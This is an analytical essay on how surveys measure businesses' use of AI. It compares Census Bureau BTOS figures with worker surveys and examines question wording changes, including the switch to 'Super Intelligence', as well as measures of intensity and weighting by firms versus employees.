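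The polling company Gallup gets higher figures because it asks about AI of any kind and counts everyone who uses it at work at least a few times a year. It surveyed 23,068 employees in August 2025, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that 45 percent used AI that often, up from 40 percent the previous quarter. Gallup put the share at half in early 2026. Its November 2026 report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, gave 53 percent for the third quarter.

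Using AI a few times a year is a much lower threshold than using it within the two-week window in BTOS. Only 23 percent of employees in the August 2025 survey used AI a few times a week or more.

The weekly figure from the Real-Time Population Survey is the best evidence that BTOS misses a lot of AI use. Anyone who uses AI for work is employed somewhere that AI is in use, so the share of employees whose workplace uses AI can't be lower than the share who use it themselves. Yet BTOS, weighted by employment, found that 32 percent of employees were in workplaces that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, while the worker survey found that 35 percent used it for work themselves in a single week in November.

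The AI-using firms in BTOS had too few employees to account for the 35 percent of workers who used AI that week, even if every one of those employees had used it. Many employees of such firms don't use AI, so the true share of workers employed at AI-using firms must be well above 35 percent. If half the staff at these firms used AI in a given week, that share would be 70 percent, not far from the Atlanta survey's 78.

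The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people. BTOS leaves out government, farms and businesses without employees, and people who answer online questionnaires may be more willing than others to try a chatbot. These differences could easily explain a three-point gap, but the gap is that small only if everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. Under any realistic assumption, it is much larger.

Business use of AI is harder to define. A nurse who drafts a letter with a free chatbot on a personal phone is using AI for work, but the clinic's owner could honestly tell the Census Bureau that the business isn't. Early surveys that Allen cites found a fair amount of use that managers hadn't approved or didn't know about. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. That reasoning works for the Atlanta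 survey but is less convincing for BTOS, where far fewer respondents report any use.

Correcting even a large undercount of this kind might barely change the measured share of businesses that use AI. Suppose every firm with 250 or more employees had been using AI that winter, whatever its respondent answered. Those firms have 56 percent of all employees, so the employment-weighted rate would have been at least 56 percent instead of 32. But they are only 0.9 percent of firms, so the headline rate of 18 percent would have risen by less than one point.

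The claim that 18 percent was far too low as a share of businesses therefore needs evidence about small firms, and there is some. Half of Ramp's small customers pay for AI, and Allen found that the use of large language models in the Atlanta survey was similar at firms of all sizes except the largest. But those small firms had all chosen to join a finance platform or an executive panel, and firms with fewer than five employees, which make up 57 percent of US firms, may be quite unlike them. BTOS is the only source in this dispute with a large random sample of such firms.

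## The case for measuring how much AI is used

Even a perfect count of the businesses that use AI would not measure how much they use it. A law office where one assistant drafts emails with a chatbot counts as one "yes", and so does a software company that runs on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Goldschlag lists this variation among the main difficulties in measuring AI, since some firms have formally built AI into production while at others a few employees use it now and then.

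The adoption rate also becomes less informative as it rises. At 95 percent, it could rise by only five more points, however much more AI businesses used. The share of businesses that use email, for example, is no longer very informative. The national BTOS rate is only about 25 percent, but among very large firms in the leading sectors, it reached 50 to 60 percent last winter. The rate will therefore stop being useful first where AI use is heaviest.

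Sales of AI have grown much faster than the number of users. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* notes that revenue at Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, grew fivefold between January and August 2025. The BTOS adoption rate a little more than doubled over the longer period from the start of 2024 to September 2025. Revenue is a rough guide because it includes foreign customers and any business that Anthropic won from competitors. Still, some of the growth probably came from existing customers buying more, which doesn't affect an adoption rate.

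The Census Bureau made this problem worse when it changed the wording of its question in November 2025. The bureau explains that the old question was about production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. That made it a rough filter for serious use. The new question counts more users but groups those who only draft emails with heavy users.

### Two economies with the same adoption rate

Imagine two economies, each with 1,000 firms of ten employees who work 40 hours a week. In both, 250 firms use AI. In economy A, one person at each of those firms uses it for an hour a week to write emails. In economy B, every employee at those firms uses it for ten hours a week.

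| | Economy A | Economy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that use AI | 25% | 25% |
| Workers who use AI | 2.5% | 25% |
| Weekly hours per user | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all working hours spent using AI | 0.06% | 6.25% |

A survey like BTOS would give 25 percent for both, although people in B spend 100 times as many hours using AI. If each hour with AI saves 15 minutes, A saves 62.5 hours a week, equivalent to about one and a half full-time jobs. B saves 6,250 hours, equivalent to about 156 jobs out of 10,000. If A turned into B over the next year, the official rate would still be 25 percent.

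A survey of workers would find ten times as many users in B, but it would need to ask how many hours they use AI to find the rest of the difference. Hours of use can also mislead. If a firm in B replaced its employees' chatbot sessions with agents that work overnight, its staff would spend less time using AI while AI did more of the work.

### What the AI supplement found

The AI supplement of winter 2025–26 was the Census Bureau's most detailed attempt to measure more than whether businesses use AI. The bureau added questions on employees' use because people who rely on the data wanted to know which tasks AI was helping with, according to its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), a filing with the White House budget office.

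Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the form. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and information technology at 41 percent. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common.

The number of functions in which a business uses AI measures breadth of use, which is only loosely related to the amount of use. A programming firm that writes nearly all its code with AI might tick one box, for the services it provides, while another firm could tick six after trying a chatbot once in each department. A small business may hardly have more than three functions, and small businesses dominate these percentages because each firm counts equally, whatever its size.

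Measuring the breadth of AI use does seem to provide some information that the adoption rate lacks. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, or for more tasks, tended to report better commercial performance. Use in more functions was also associated with reported job cuts, but employees' use for more tasks was not once the economists controlled for functions and investment. Successful firms may have more money and time for AI, so the link with performance doesn't show that AI improved it.

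The results for employees' tasks were similar. About 65 percent of firms whose employees used generative AI limited it to three or fewer types of task, according to TechInformed. Writing or editing was the most common, at 85 percent, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50 percent and analyzing documents at 47 percent.

Employees used AI for work at 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used AI. One of several possible reasons for the discrepancy is that the form businesses filled in, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), asked about the business's use over the last two weeks but employees' use over the last six months. If an employee had last used ChatGPT in September, a respondent in December could correctly answer "no" for the business and "yes" for employees.

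The bureau also used different examples in the two questions. It listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition when asking about the business, and everyday tasks such as writing emails and summarizing documents when asking about employees. An owner who didn't think of a chatbot when reading the first list might think of one when reading the second. Businesses that said they used AI in none of the 15 functions still got the question about employees, so they could report such use.

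Some of the gap probably reflects real differences between what a business has adopted and what its staff do. Bonney and colleagues found employee use at firms that reported no use by the business, and the reverse. A shop might have a customer-service chatbot on its website, for example, while nobody on its staff uses AI. Given the gap, at least five percent of firms must have reported employee use without business use, and because some firms reported only business use, the share with either kind must be above 23 percent.

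The published rates don't show how much of the gap comes from the different time periods. The bureau could find out by comparing the answers on business functions with those on employees, since both cover six months. Even then, the figure for employees would depend on what one respondent knew about everyone else's work.

Only one question in the supplement came close to measuring how much businesses used AI. The bureau asked businesses that had used AI to perform employees' tasks whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large, and 71 percent said small. The form had no question on how often or for how many hours people used AI, or on how much the business spent on it.

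The Census Bureau has asked firms before how much they use AI. In the ABS for 2017, firms reported how much of their production used AI, and in the 2019 survey they could describe their use as low, moderate or high. The bureau may ask about spending next. Goldschlag reports that it planned a question on firms' AI expenses for the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. But data from that survey are slow to come out, and in mid-2026 the latest available were for 2023.

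The bureau also wants to repeat the AI supplement. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of a federal notice, describes a plan to move three AI questions into the regular BTOS form. The questions would cover the use of generative AI and its effects on the number of employees and on new employees, but not how much AI a business uses.

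Statistics Denmark has asked firms which kinds of AI they use and in which business functions. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers and concludes that treating AI as a single category hides important differences in who adopts it and what they use.

### Which tasks workers use AI for

Workers know more about how they use AI than their employers do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey to measure adoption separately for hundreds of occupations and tasks. It pools four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, some of whom were not employed.

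Each worker typed in a job title, which the researchers matched to a detailed occupation. They then showed the worker the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from O*NET, a Labor Department database of what jobs involve. The worker ticked the tasks that were part of the job, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helped with.

The occupation index is the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI for their job. It ranges from 87 percent among computer and information research scientists to 5 percent among animal caretakers. The task index is the share of workers doing a given task who use generative AI for it. It is highest, at 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and is zero for driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

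Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent had rates above 70 percent, and no task reached 70 percent. "Shallow" here means that many people in the same line of work don't use AI, not that users make little use of it.

The task alone explained about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Also accounting for differences between individual workers raised that to 44 percent. Some people use AI across much of their job while others with similar tasks hardly use it, so one answer from a firm can cover very different habits.

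Use also seems to spread within a person's job over time. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Keen users starting sooner could explain part of this gap, but two further tests also suggested that experience with AI in one area leads people to use it in others. If so, AI use at a firm can keep growing for years after the firm first reports using it.

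To show what adoption contributes to the economy, Bick and colleagues use a simple formula:

Productivity gain = Σ (ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ)

For each task *t*, ω is the task's share of all work, *a* is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much more productive AI makes them. Σ adds up the results for all tasks. Suppose that writing reports makes up 5 percent of all work, half the people who write reports use AI, and it makes them 20 percent more productive. The gain to the whole economy is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2, or half a percent. The share of firms that use AI doesn't directly provide any of these three numbers.

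The indexes are still based on a yes-or-no question, though about tasks instead of whole businesses, so someone who uses AI for one report a month can count the same as someone who uses it for every report. They also omit tasks outside each occupation's top ten. The rankings were fairly stable between rounds, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks, but some individual rates are unreliable because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 randomly chosen people, a rate of 60 percent would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

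### How often and for how long

Measuring how often people use AI gives a very different picture from measuring whether they use it. In Gallup's August 2025 survey, only about half of the employees who used AI at work did so a few times a week or more. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, although most of the executives' firms used it. Executives' own hours are weak evidence of how much their staff use AI, but they show that adoption can be high even when people spend little time using it.

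The Real-Time Population Survey also asks users how many hours they spend with generative AI. Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using it for their jobs rose by more than ten percentage points between November 2024 and May 2026, to 45 percent, while average weekly hours per user stayed flat. Most of the growth in total hours therefore came from new users. Experienced users' hours could still have risen if newcomers used it only a little and kept the average down.

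Computer records can measure AI use without relying on anyone's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a working paper from OpenAI, studies companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations. Weekly active users per employee shows how widely a company's staff use the product, and messages per active user shows how much each user uses it. Output tokens per employee measures how much text the model produces for each employee, where a token is a word or part of a word.

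These measures can reverse a conclusion based on adoption alone. Larger firms were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but among adopters, larger firms used it less per employee. Someone looking only at adoption rates would assume that the largest companies used AI most intensively. The finding covers one product, and large companies may have other AI tools that these records don't include.

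Among publicly traded adopters, the companies that generated the most text per employee tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee. The pattern held among firms of similar size in the same broad industry. This makes intensity worth measuring, but it doesn't show that heavy use raises revenue, since highly profitable firms can afford more AI.

### Adopting, using, investing and innovating

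A statistical office has to decide what it is counting before it measures how much AI a firm uses. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that economists often describe firms as adopting, using, investing in or innovating with AI as if these were the same thing, and rarely specify which one their data record. For example, a firm can invest in a system that nobody uses, or use a free chatbot without investing anything.

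Castellacci's example is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 the firm gave an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP access to KPMG's records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive, so "adoption" seems too weak a word for what the firm did.

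Castellacci proposes counting applications instead of firms. An application is a particular technology used in a particular business function for a particular purpose. Each can be classified by four features:

- whether it is new to the market or only to the firm
- whether the firm built the technology or bought it
- whether the AI analyzes data, recognizes things such as images, or generates content
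- whether the goal is to save money, serve customers better or find new knowledge

This classification includes two kinds of use that fall between plain adoption and innovation. KPMG's assistant is close to the first, which Castellacci calls co-invention, a new use for technology that someone else developed. The second is internalization, in which a firm builds for itself something it could have bought. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the AI was for, even though BTOS and European surveys collect some information on this.

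The argument explains why firms that all answer "yes" can get very different results from AI. It is less helpful for measuring how much AI firms use, because an application that one person tried and one that the whole company depends on would each count once. Applications would also be difficult to count in a national survey. By Castellacci's definition, a small firm that uses one chatbot subscription in ten functions has ten applications, but its owner would probably report one.

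### The reply from defenders of a simple question

Depth is much harder to report than adoption. A respondent can answer "yes" if they know of one case of AI use, but to report total hours they would need to know what everyone at the business had been doing. The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a draft script for testing the supplement, includes questions about whether people would need company records or a colleague's help to answer. It also includes a question about what they understand by "a small number" of tasks, since three tasks might be a lot for a bakery but almost nothing for a bank.

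Broad categories would make such questions easier. Jarmin says the bureau learned from its survey of management practices that businesses can answer qualitative questions, so a choice between low, moderate and high use may be realistic. But people's idea of "high" changes. A firm that called its AI use high in 2019 might call the same amount low today, so the bureau could record no change, or even a decline, while actual use grew.

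Detailed questions also take more of respondents' time. The Census Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* (2025) takes about 10 minutes, and the version with the AI supplement takes about 20. Over the supplement's 117,000 responses, the extra 10 minutes added about 19,500 hours of unpaid work. The survey is voluntary and only about one business in ten answers it, so doubling the time it takes could also discourage some of those that do.

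AI can change considerably while a statistical office prepares its questions. The bureau drafted its testing script in December 2024, finished testing in June 2025, began collecting answers that November and published the results on May 7, 2026, more than 16 months after the draft. Researchers outside government also have trouble keeping a series consistent. The hours series in the Real-Time Population Survey starts in November 2024 because the answer categories changed after the August round, so earlier figures aren't comparable.

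These objections apply most strongly to asking one person at each business, every two weeks, how much AI everyone there uses. They apply less to asking workers how many hours they use AI themselves, or asking a firm's accountants what it spent on AI over a year. Goldschlag recommends adding questions about AI, including how intensively people use it, to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households. A firm's accounts may not separate AI from other software, but they are a better source for spending than a respondent's memory is for hours of use.

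Agencies would still need the adoption rate even if they had good data on intensity. An average of hours or spending across all businesses has to include those with none, so agencies have to count them. In BTOS, about three-quarters of businesses still don't report using AI, so for now the yes-or-no question is still informative about most of the economy.

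## How the wording of the question changes the result

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has used three versions of its yes-or-no question about AI. All three cover the previous two weeks. Willison quotes each of them from the bureau's documents and data files:

| First used | What the bureau asks about | Examples on the form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition |
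| November 17, 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | The same four |
| October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | Data analysis, generating marketing or code, customer service agents, forecasting or pricing, visual quality control |

The measured rate of AI adoption rose from about 10 percent under the first version of the question to 17.3 percent in the first round of the second. The third version seems to have made little difference so far. Both effects are hard to measure because the bureau switched the whole sample to the new wording at once each time, and other things changed too.

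### Why the bureau started with a narrow question

The bureau wanted its first question to capture significant uses of AI. Allen notes that chatbots have made these uses hard to tell apart from experiments and incidental use. A baker who asks a chatbot to reword a staff notice has used AI, but not to make bread. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 3.7 percent of businesses said yes to the first question in September 2023.

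Production is harder to separate from other work in an accounting firm than in a bakery. An accountant who uses AI to draft a letter to a client is arguably producing a service, while an office manager at a factory who uses it to draft the same letter is not producing goods. The first question therefore probably excluded a larger share of AI use in some industries than in others.

People who used the figures could also forget what the question left out. On November 20, 2025, the bureau released results based on the old wording. The Economist used them in *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* to estimate that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp drop among firms with more than 250 employees. It concluded that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy".

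Three days before that release, the bureau had begun collecting answers to the broader question, but it did not announce the change until December 3. Willison found that about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025. About 30 percent said yes to the new one by February 2026, and about 40 percent by October. The use of AI in production may have fallen, or the dip may have been noise, since a rate of 12 percent among about 440 large firms per round has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Either way, the dip was weak evidence about demand for AI in general.

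### What the bureau learned from interviews

The U.S. Census Bureau tests new questions in cognitive interviews, in which a respondent works through the form while an interviewer asks how they understood each question and arrived at each answer. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan to test the second AI supplement in up to 30 interviews, held in two rounds by telephone or video call and lasting up to 45 minutes each.

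The most useful finding, which Ramp quotes, is that some people who at first said no turned out to be using AI in back-office work. A "no" from such a business could be correct under the old wording, but the question missed uses that people wanted to know about. The Census Bureau told the White House budget office that its AI data were among the most requested BTOS products, and it designed the new supplement to cover business functions beyond production. Broadening the regular question brought it into line with the supplement.

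Thirty interviews can reveal a common misunderstanding but are too few to measure how common it is. If one respondent in ten misreads a question, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen respondents will misread it. But the interviews could not show whether the true share was 5 percent or 20 percent. The bureau also gave priority to businesses that had already reported using AI, which made it easier to find uses that people had failed to report than to find people who said yes by mistake. The interviewers planned only "minimal probing" of the regular questions because the interviews were mainly about the supplement.

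### How much the rate jumped in each industry

Allen compared the last results under the old wording with the average of the four rounds to the end of 2025. Among five large industries, manufacturing had the largest percentage increase (159 percent) and professional services the smallest (47 percent). The levels below are calculated from Allen's changes and growth rates, except for the new national figure, which comes from Kent Applied's table.

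| Industry | Old wording, September 2025 | New wording, end of 2025 | Rise in points | Rise in percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 159% |
| Finance | about 17% | about 30% | about 13 | about 80% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 10.6 | 47% |
| All businesses | 9.6% | 17.5% | 7.9 | 82% |

This is roughly what we would expect if the old question was stricter for factories. AI used in manufacturers' offices began to count in November 2025. In professional services, much of the office work is the product, so more of the AI use already counted under the old question.

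The differences make it risky to join the two series. One way to estimate what the new question would have found in September 2025 is to multiply all the old rates by 1.8, the national ratio. That gives about 8.5 percent for manufacturing, well below the 12 percent the bureau measured soon afterward, and about 41 percent for professional services, well above the actual 33.

The new wording also changed the pattern by size. Allen notes that the smallest and largest firms had the highest rates under the old question. Size matters more under the new one, and at the end of 2025 the smallest firms had about the same rate as other firms with fewer than 20 employees. A large firm is more likely to answer yes to a question about AI use in any function simply because it has more functions. If each function independently has a 5 percent chance of using AI, a business with three functions has a 14 percent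 chance of using it somewhere, and one with ten has a 40 percent chance.

### What else changed that November

The survey stopped during the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* dates the last result under the old wording to October 5. The first result under the new wording covers the two weeks to November 16. Poleg's trend line for the old series rises by 4.4 points a year from August 2024, or about half a point over six weeks. Even if adoption had grown twice as fast during the shutdown, growth would account for only about one point of the jump.

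The new wording began on November 17, the same day as the AI supplement, which doubled the time needed to fill in the form. A long form with many questions about AI might have discouraged businesses with no interest in the subject from responding, which would have raised the measured adoption rate.

If so, the rate should have dropped when the supplement ended on February 8, 2026 and the form returned to its normal length, but it did not. The six panels averaged 17.9 percent with the supplement and 18.9 percent when they next answered without it. In the first panel to go through both forms, the rate was 17.3 percent with the supplement and 17.5 percent without it.

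It is still possible that the supplement taught people what counts as AI and that they remembered this 12 weeks later. Allen raises the possibility that respondents kept treating the question as one about substantial use even after it changed, which would have the opposite effect. Neither kind of memory should have affected most of the businesses that joined the survey in July 2026, because they had not received the supplement and had last seen the old question, if ever, at least a year earlier. The new sample's first round gave 21.8 percent, against 21.5 percent in the old sample's last round, so either both effects were small or they canceled out.

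The reported rate rose 7.3 points, from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in the first round with the new wording. Subtracting half a point for growth leaves close to seven points due to the wording. The bureau used the same examples and the same yearly sample before and after the change, so neither can have caused the jump.

The break also makes it hard to tell whether adoption has sped up since. Under the old question, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025. Under the new question, it rose by 5.4 points in 36 weeks, equivalent to almost 8 points, or about 46 percent, a year. Growth since the break looks faster in points but slower in percent, partly because the broader question starts from a higher level.

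Other questions that depend on the definition of an AI user have the same problem. Tabarrok compares how businesses described AI's effect on their total employment in the bureau's two supplements. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent. But the first supplement was about AI in production, while the second also covered businesses that used AI only for tasks such as writing marketing copy. Those businesses are probably less likely to hire or dismiss anyone because of AI, so the small decline doesn't show that AI's effect on jobs has weakened.

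### The 7 percent and the 17 percent

Citing a 2026 work by Bick and colleagues, Castellacci reports that 7 percent of US firms say they use AI when asked about producing goods or services, and 17 percent when asked about any business function. Castellacci doesn't mention whether the same firms answered both questions.

The 17 percent figure matches the first BTOS rounds under the new wording, in November 2025. Under the old wording, the figure had passed 7 percent around the start of that year and was near 10 percent by September. If the 7 and 17 percent figures both come from the regular survey, they are most of a year apart, and about three of the ten points between them reflect growth in AI use rather than the change in wording.

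The figures could instead come from the AI supplement, in which each business reported its use of AI function by function. The same firms would then have answered about production and other functions at the same time, and ten points would be a better estimate of the effect than seven. Castellacci's sentence is consistent with either source. Until someone establishes which is correct, the before-and-after comparison is the safer basis for an estimate.

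### AI that respondents don't recognize

No wording can capture AI that the respondent doesn't think of as AI. The four examples on the form until at least late 2025 were mostly names of techniques, such as natural language processing, and a shopkeeper who uses ChatGPT every day may not know that it relies on that technique.

Other surveys give respondents more guidance. The Real-Time Population Survey, which Allen quotes, tells people that generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and it names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. The Atlanta survey lists technologies, so people can tick "robotics" without deciding whether a robot counts as AI. These differences could lead to different results even if all three surveys questioned the same businesses.

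AI features inside ordinary software are the hardest case. An email program may use machine learning to filter spam, and an accounting package may use it to sort receipts. The bureau's question, read literally, covers both, since machine learning is the first example on the old list and accounting is a business function. If everyone read it that way, nearly every business with a computer would have to say yes, and the adoption rate would be useless. Most people presumably report only the tools they think of as AI.

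When a survey asks about "AI" by name, the reported adoption rate depends on what respondents count as AI. If a software company adds an "AI" label to a feature that its customers have had for years, some of them may start answering yes although nothing about their work has changed. If people stop noticing AI because it has become routine, the rate could understate actual use. Keeping the wording fixed does not prevent these problems, because respondents' understanding of the words can still change.

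### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Both terms cover the same technologies, as Thorne (2026) points out in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*. The Census Bureau cites the order as its reason for changing the survey starting with the October 19 collection, only 20 days later. By comparison, it had set aside three months to test the AI supplement and finished almost three months late.

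There were good reasons to expect the new term to confuse respondents. Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than people, and a plumbing business would be unlikely to report using one in the last two weeks. The old term is also more familiar. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reported that Google users in all 50 states searched for it more often than for the new one. However, the form explains that SI is what people used to call AI, and the businesses in the first rounds had answered the AI version 12 weeks earlier.

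In an older experiment, researchers asked some Americans whether AI needed careful management, others whether robots did, and others about both. The choice of term did not change the responses, according to *Appendix C* of the study. Wording may still matter in surveys of AI adoption, because a business has to decide whether its own software counts as AI, while people can have an opinion about a technology without knowing exactly what the term covers.

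Kent Applied's table gives 24.6 percent for the last round before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent. The table agrees with the Census Bureau's own publications where they overlap. Both give 19.8 percent for the round that closed on May 3, 2026, and both put the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The bureau released another round on December 3, but Newsroom America's report on it doesn't give an AI rate.

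The fall from 24.6 to 24.2 percent is too small to mean much, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points and comes from a different panel. It is better to compare each panel with its own result 12 weeks earlier:

| Two weeks ending | "Super Intelligence" wording | Same panel 12 weeks earlier, "AI" wording | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 18, 2026 | 24.2% | 21.8% | +2.4 points |
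| November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | 22.4% | +2.6 points |

In the six rounds before the change, the rate was on average 2.5 points higher than 12 weeks earlier. By this comparison, the new term had no effect. But a straight line drawn through the same six rounds would have reached 25.1 and then 25.7 percent, and the actual results were 0.9 and 0.7 points lower. The new term may therefore have lowered the measured rate by up to about a point, far less than the seven-point rise in the bureau's rate in November 2025.

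Figures for single industries are more likely to mislead. In health care and social assistance, the rate rose from 24.8 to 27.6 percent from one round to the next, then fell to 24.6 percent when the wording changed. Because the rate had been about as low before the rise, the fall may not show a strong reaction to the new term. Compared with the same panels 12 weeks earlier, the rate rose by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

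The "do not know" answers are the clearest sign of confusion. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put their share at 13.9 percent after the change, and noted that nobody had established a link between these answers and the new name. Allen's figure for late 2025 was 10 to 11 percent. The rise could have begun before October, though in health care and social assistance only about 9 percent of businesses answered neither yes nor no in the last round before the change.

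Suppose the new term did cause the extra three points or so. If those respondents would otherwise all have said yes, the rate under the old term would have reached about 28 percent by November 1, up more than three points in four weeks. The rate had never grown nearly that fast, so most of them would probably have said no, because they were sure that they didn't use AI but less sure about SI. Such a switch would hardly change the published rate, because the bureau keeps both answers in the denominator.

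### Did the examples change on the same day?

The list of examples also changed, from techniques to tasks that AI does in a business, such as writing code, setting prices or answering customers. A business owner would find these tasks much easier to recognize, so the new list may have led more people to say yes.

Willison quotes the old examples from wording the bureau announced in December 2025 and the new ones from the form it began using on October 19, 2026. The bureau could have replaced the examples at any time in between. It labeled its 2025 forms version 4 and the "Super Intelligence" form version 5, so it may have rewritten the examples for an earlier printing of version 5 and changed only the terms in October.

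If the list was already in use by the summer, the panel comparison is a fair test of the new term. If the list first appeared on October 19, the stable rate shows only that the two changes together had little effect. For example, the unfamiliar term could have lowered the rate by two points while the clearer examples raised it by two. The bureau could settle the question by publishing the forms from July to October 2026.

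### How a split sample would isolate the effect

The bureau could have measured the effect of the wording more directly with a split sample, by randomly dividing the businesses in a round into two halves and giving each half a different wording. Both halves would have answered in the same two weeks, with the same economy, news and length of form, so any difference larger than chance would have come from the wording.

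Pollsters routinely assign respondents at random to different versions of a questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the questionnaire for a February survey about AI, includes an instruction to assign each person to one of two forms this way. Respondents to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) already answer online with individual login codes, so the bureau could do the same without mailing anything extra.

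With about 20,000 responses in a round, each wording would get about 10,000. At a rate of 25 percent, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.6 points and a 90 percent margin of error of one point either way. Six rounds would cover all the panels and reduce the margin to 0.4 points. A single round would have been enough to detect the seven-point effect in November 2025, which was about 15 times the standard error of the difference at that time.

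The bureau could even separate the new term from the new examples by using four versions of the form:

| | Old examples | New examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Artificial Intelligence" | 5,000 responses | 5,000 responses |
| "Super Intelligence" | 5,000 responses | 5,000 responses |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the term, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the examples. Each comparison would use all 20,000 responses, so testing two changes would be as precise as testing one.

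Splitting the sample would give the bureau half as many responses for each wording while the test ran, making its published rate less precise. The loss of precision would be greatest for small groups. Only about 440 large firms answer each round, so with 220 in each half, the margin of error for the difference between the wordings would be almost eight percentage points.

It is also doubtful whether the executive order still allows the bureau to ask half its sample about "Artificial Intelligence". But the bureau could use answers it already has. Many businesses answered shortly before and after each change, and the bureau can match their forms. It could count how many switched from "yes" to "no" or "do not know" when the term changed, and compare that with the number over an earlier 12 weeks with no change in wording. Some businesses switch in any period, because they stop using AI or because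 a different person fills in the form. An unusually high number of switches in October and November 2026 would suggest that the new wording caused some of them.

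## Counting firms, jobs or workers

In a hypothetical economy of ten businesses, nine are cafés with ten employees each and one is an insurance company with 910. Only the insurer uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it themselves. A journalist could report any of three figures as the AI adoption rate: 10 percent of businesses use AI, 91 percent of employees work for a business that uses it, and 30 percent of employees use it themselves.

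The same confusion explains part of the gap between the 18 percent in BTOS and the 78 percent in the Atlanta survey. The published data are detailed enough to estimate how much.

### Three rates and their formulas

Firms can be divided into size classes. For each class *k*, *f* is its share of all firms, *e* is its share of all employees, *r* is the share of its firms that use AI, and *u* is the share of its employees who use AI themselves. Σ is the sum over all classes.

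Firm-weighted rate = Σ (fₖ × rₖ)

Employment-weighted rate = Σ (eₖ × rₖ)

Share of workers who use AI = Σ (eₖ × uₖ)

The firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates use the same answers from the same businesses, so they differ only if AI use varies with business size. Calculating the share of workers who use AI requires *u*, which BTOS does not measure.

The table below applies the two business formulas to Willison's averages for the six rounds ending October 4, 2026, with the four smallest classes combined. The shares of firms and jobs come from Allen.

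| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.7% | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | about 23 | about 34 |

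Firms with 250 or more employees account for less than half a percentage point of the firm-weighted AI adoption rate but two-thirds of the employment-weighted rate. If AI use among these firms rose by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, the firm-weighted rate would rise by about 0.1 points and the employment-weighted rate by 5.6 points.

The Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the bureau, says those smaller firms make up 90 percent of all US firms, so they carried most of the weight in the headline rate.

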